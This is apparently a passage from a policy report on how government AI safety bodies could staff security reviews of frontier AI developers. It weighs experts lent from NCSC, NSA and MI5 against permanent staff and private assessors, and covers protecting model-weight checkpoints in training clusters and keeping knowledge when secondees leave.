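| Choosing which state methods to test against | A loan | The lender has current intelligence |
| Planning a mock attack and judging the result | A loan | The work takes experience of real intrusions |
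| Judging whether a foreign service could recruit an employee or pressure a supplier | A loan | The work takes counter-intelligence experience |
| Finding every copy of the weights and every program that can read them | Permanent staff | The team has to keep up with how developers train and run models |
| Comparing developers and checking repairs a year later | Permanent staff | Someone has to remember the earlier review |
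| Reading internal records, interviewing staff and attacking live systems | Legal power or the company's consent | An expert can't examine systems the company keeps closed |
| Ordering repairs or imposing a fine | Legal power | Expertise gives nobody the authority to do this |

Experts for the third step might have to come from outside the cyber agencies. Those agencies know how intruders get into networks, but in Britain MI5, the domestic security service, specialises in catching foreign spies who recruit people, and the FBI does this work in the United States. An AI body that asked only the NCSC or the NSA for help could end up with a good assessment of a developer's servers but a weak assessment of the risk that its staff are recruited.

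More lent experts wouldn't help AISI or CAISSI with the last two steps, because a developer can refuse access to a team of any size. The AI Office has legal powers over developers, so it would benefit more from each expert it borrowed.

### Learning how a training cluster works

A training cluster is a large group of computers, connected by very fast internal networks, that work together to produce a model. Many cyber specialists have probably never worked on one, because they learned their trade on office networks, government systems or industrial equipment. They could therefore misjudge what they see there.

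For example, a transfer of several terabytes in the middle of the night would alarm an investigator at most companies but may be routine in a training cluster. Training can run for months and machines fail, so the software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished weights to restart from. An inexperienced assessor might report these transfers as suspicious or, worse, learn that they are normal and then overlook a thief who hides one more copy among them.

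The saved copies also need protecting, since a thief can run a nearly finished model. The assessor has to ask where the copies go, how long the company keeps them, and which researchers can open them. An AI engineer, who would know to ask these questions, needs to work on them with the intrusion specialist, who would know how someone might steal a researcher's login.

Security measures can also interfere with model training. Software that inspects every program on a machine may slow down a job that occupies thousands of expensive chips, so the company will resist installing it. The company can easily ignore a specialist who recommends the software without understanding this effect. Someone who knows how the cluster works could suggest monitoring the storage system instead, where fewer machines would need the software.

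Three months may be enough to learn this if the secondee works beside engineers who have run a cluster. It would take longer at a body without such engineers, and if it took six months, the number of posts in the two-year example would rise from 10.4 to 12.1. Some agency staff will start with an advantage, because GCHQ does its own AI research and the NSA's security centre works with AI companies.

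### Keeping what a secondee knows

When a secondee goes home, the AI body keeps her written methods and the skills her colleagues learned from her. It loses her judgement about cases the methods don't cover, such as whether an odd login is worth two more days of work. It also loses her access to new intelligence, so its knowledge of state attackers starts to go out of date.

The body can reduce this loss by staggering the postings. With four intrusion specialists on two-year terms, two could arrive each year, so experienced people are always there to teach the new ones. Each departing specialist could also spend her last month working beside her successor. This overlap raises the calculated total from 10.4 posts to 10.9, a small increase that avoids a complete break between specialists.

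Besides a checklist, a lent expert should leave behind a case file that records which of a company's explanations she doubted, what evidence changed her mind, and which tests she decided weren't worth doing. Her successor could then see why she passed one developer and questioned another with similar equipment. The file would contain secrets belonging to both the developer and the agency that lent her, so the regulator or institute would need secure storage and staff cleared to read it.

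Permanent staff are supposed to retain what they learn from lent experts, but they leave too. The Associated Press has reported departures from CAISI. If the only engineer who has worked with the NSA's specialists resigns, CAISI loses almost as much of that knowledge as if it had no permanent staff. At least two permanent employees should therefore follow each review from start to finish.

The lending agency also worries about losing people. The NSA's development programmes for new cybersecurity engineers can take three years, and training one Army hacker can cost half a million dollars, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Alumni Engagement Can Help America's Cyber Agencies Address Talent Gaps*, which predates the recent cuts. So a two-year loan could end before the NSA had finished training a replacement. If the secondee then took a job at an AI company, the agency would have paid to train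 her and then gone without her work.

### Hiring permanently or paying private assessors

Permanent hiring suits the engineers who trace model weights and follow up repairs. In the calculation, five of the eight places on each team could go to permanent staff, making 5.7 posts, plus 3.9 for intrusion specialists on loan. An AI body could fill some of those 3.9 posts with former agency staff, but they would gradually lose touch with current intelligence, and a small budget limits what it can offer them. Private assessors could supply people faster, especially for mock attacks that use known methods. In Britain, the NCSC planned to launch a scheme in late 2026 to give customers assurance about companies that simulate attackers, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, and this could help AISI choose a competent firm. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit the access of the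 outside evaluators they hire, or stop using them. If the AI body paid the firm itself, it would receive the full results, even embarrassing ones. Two or three lent specialists could then concentrate on the methods that private testers don't know.
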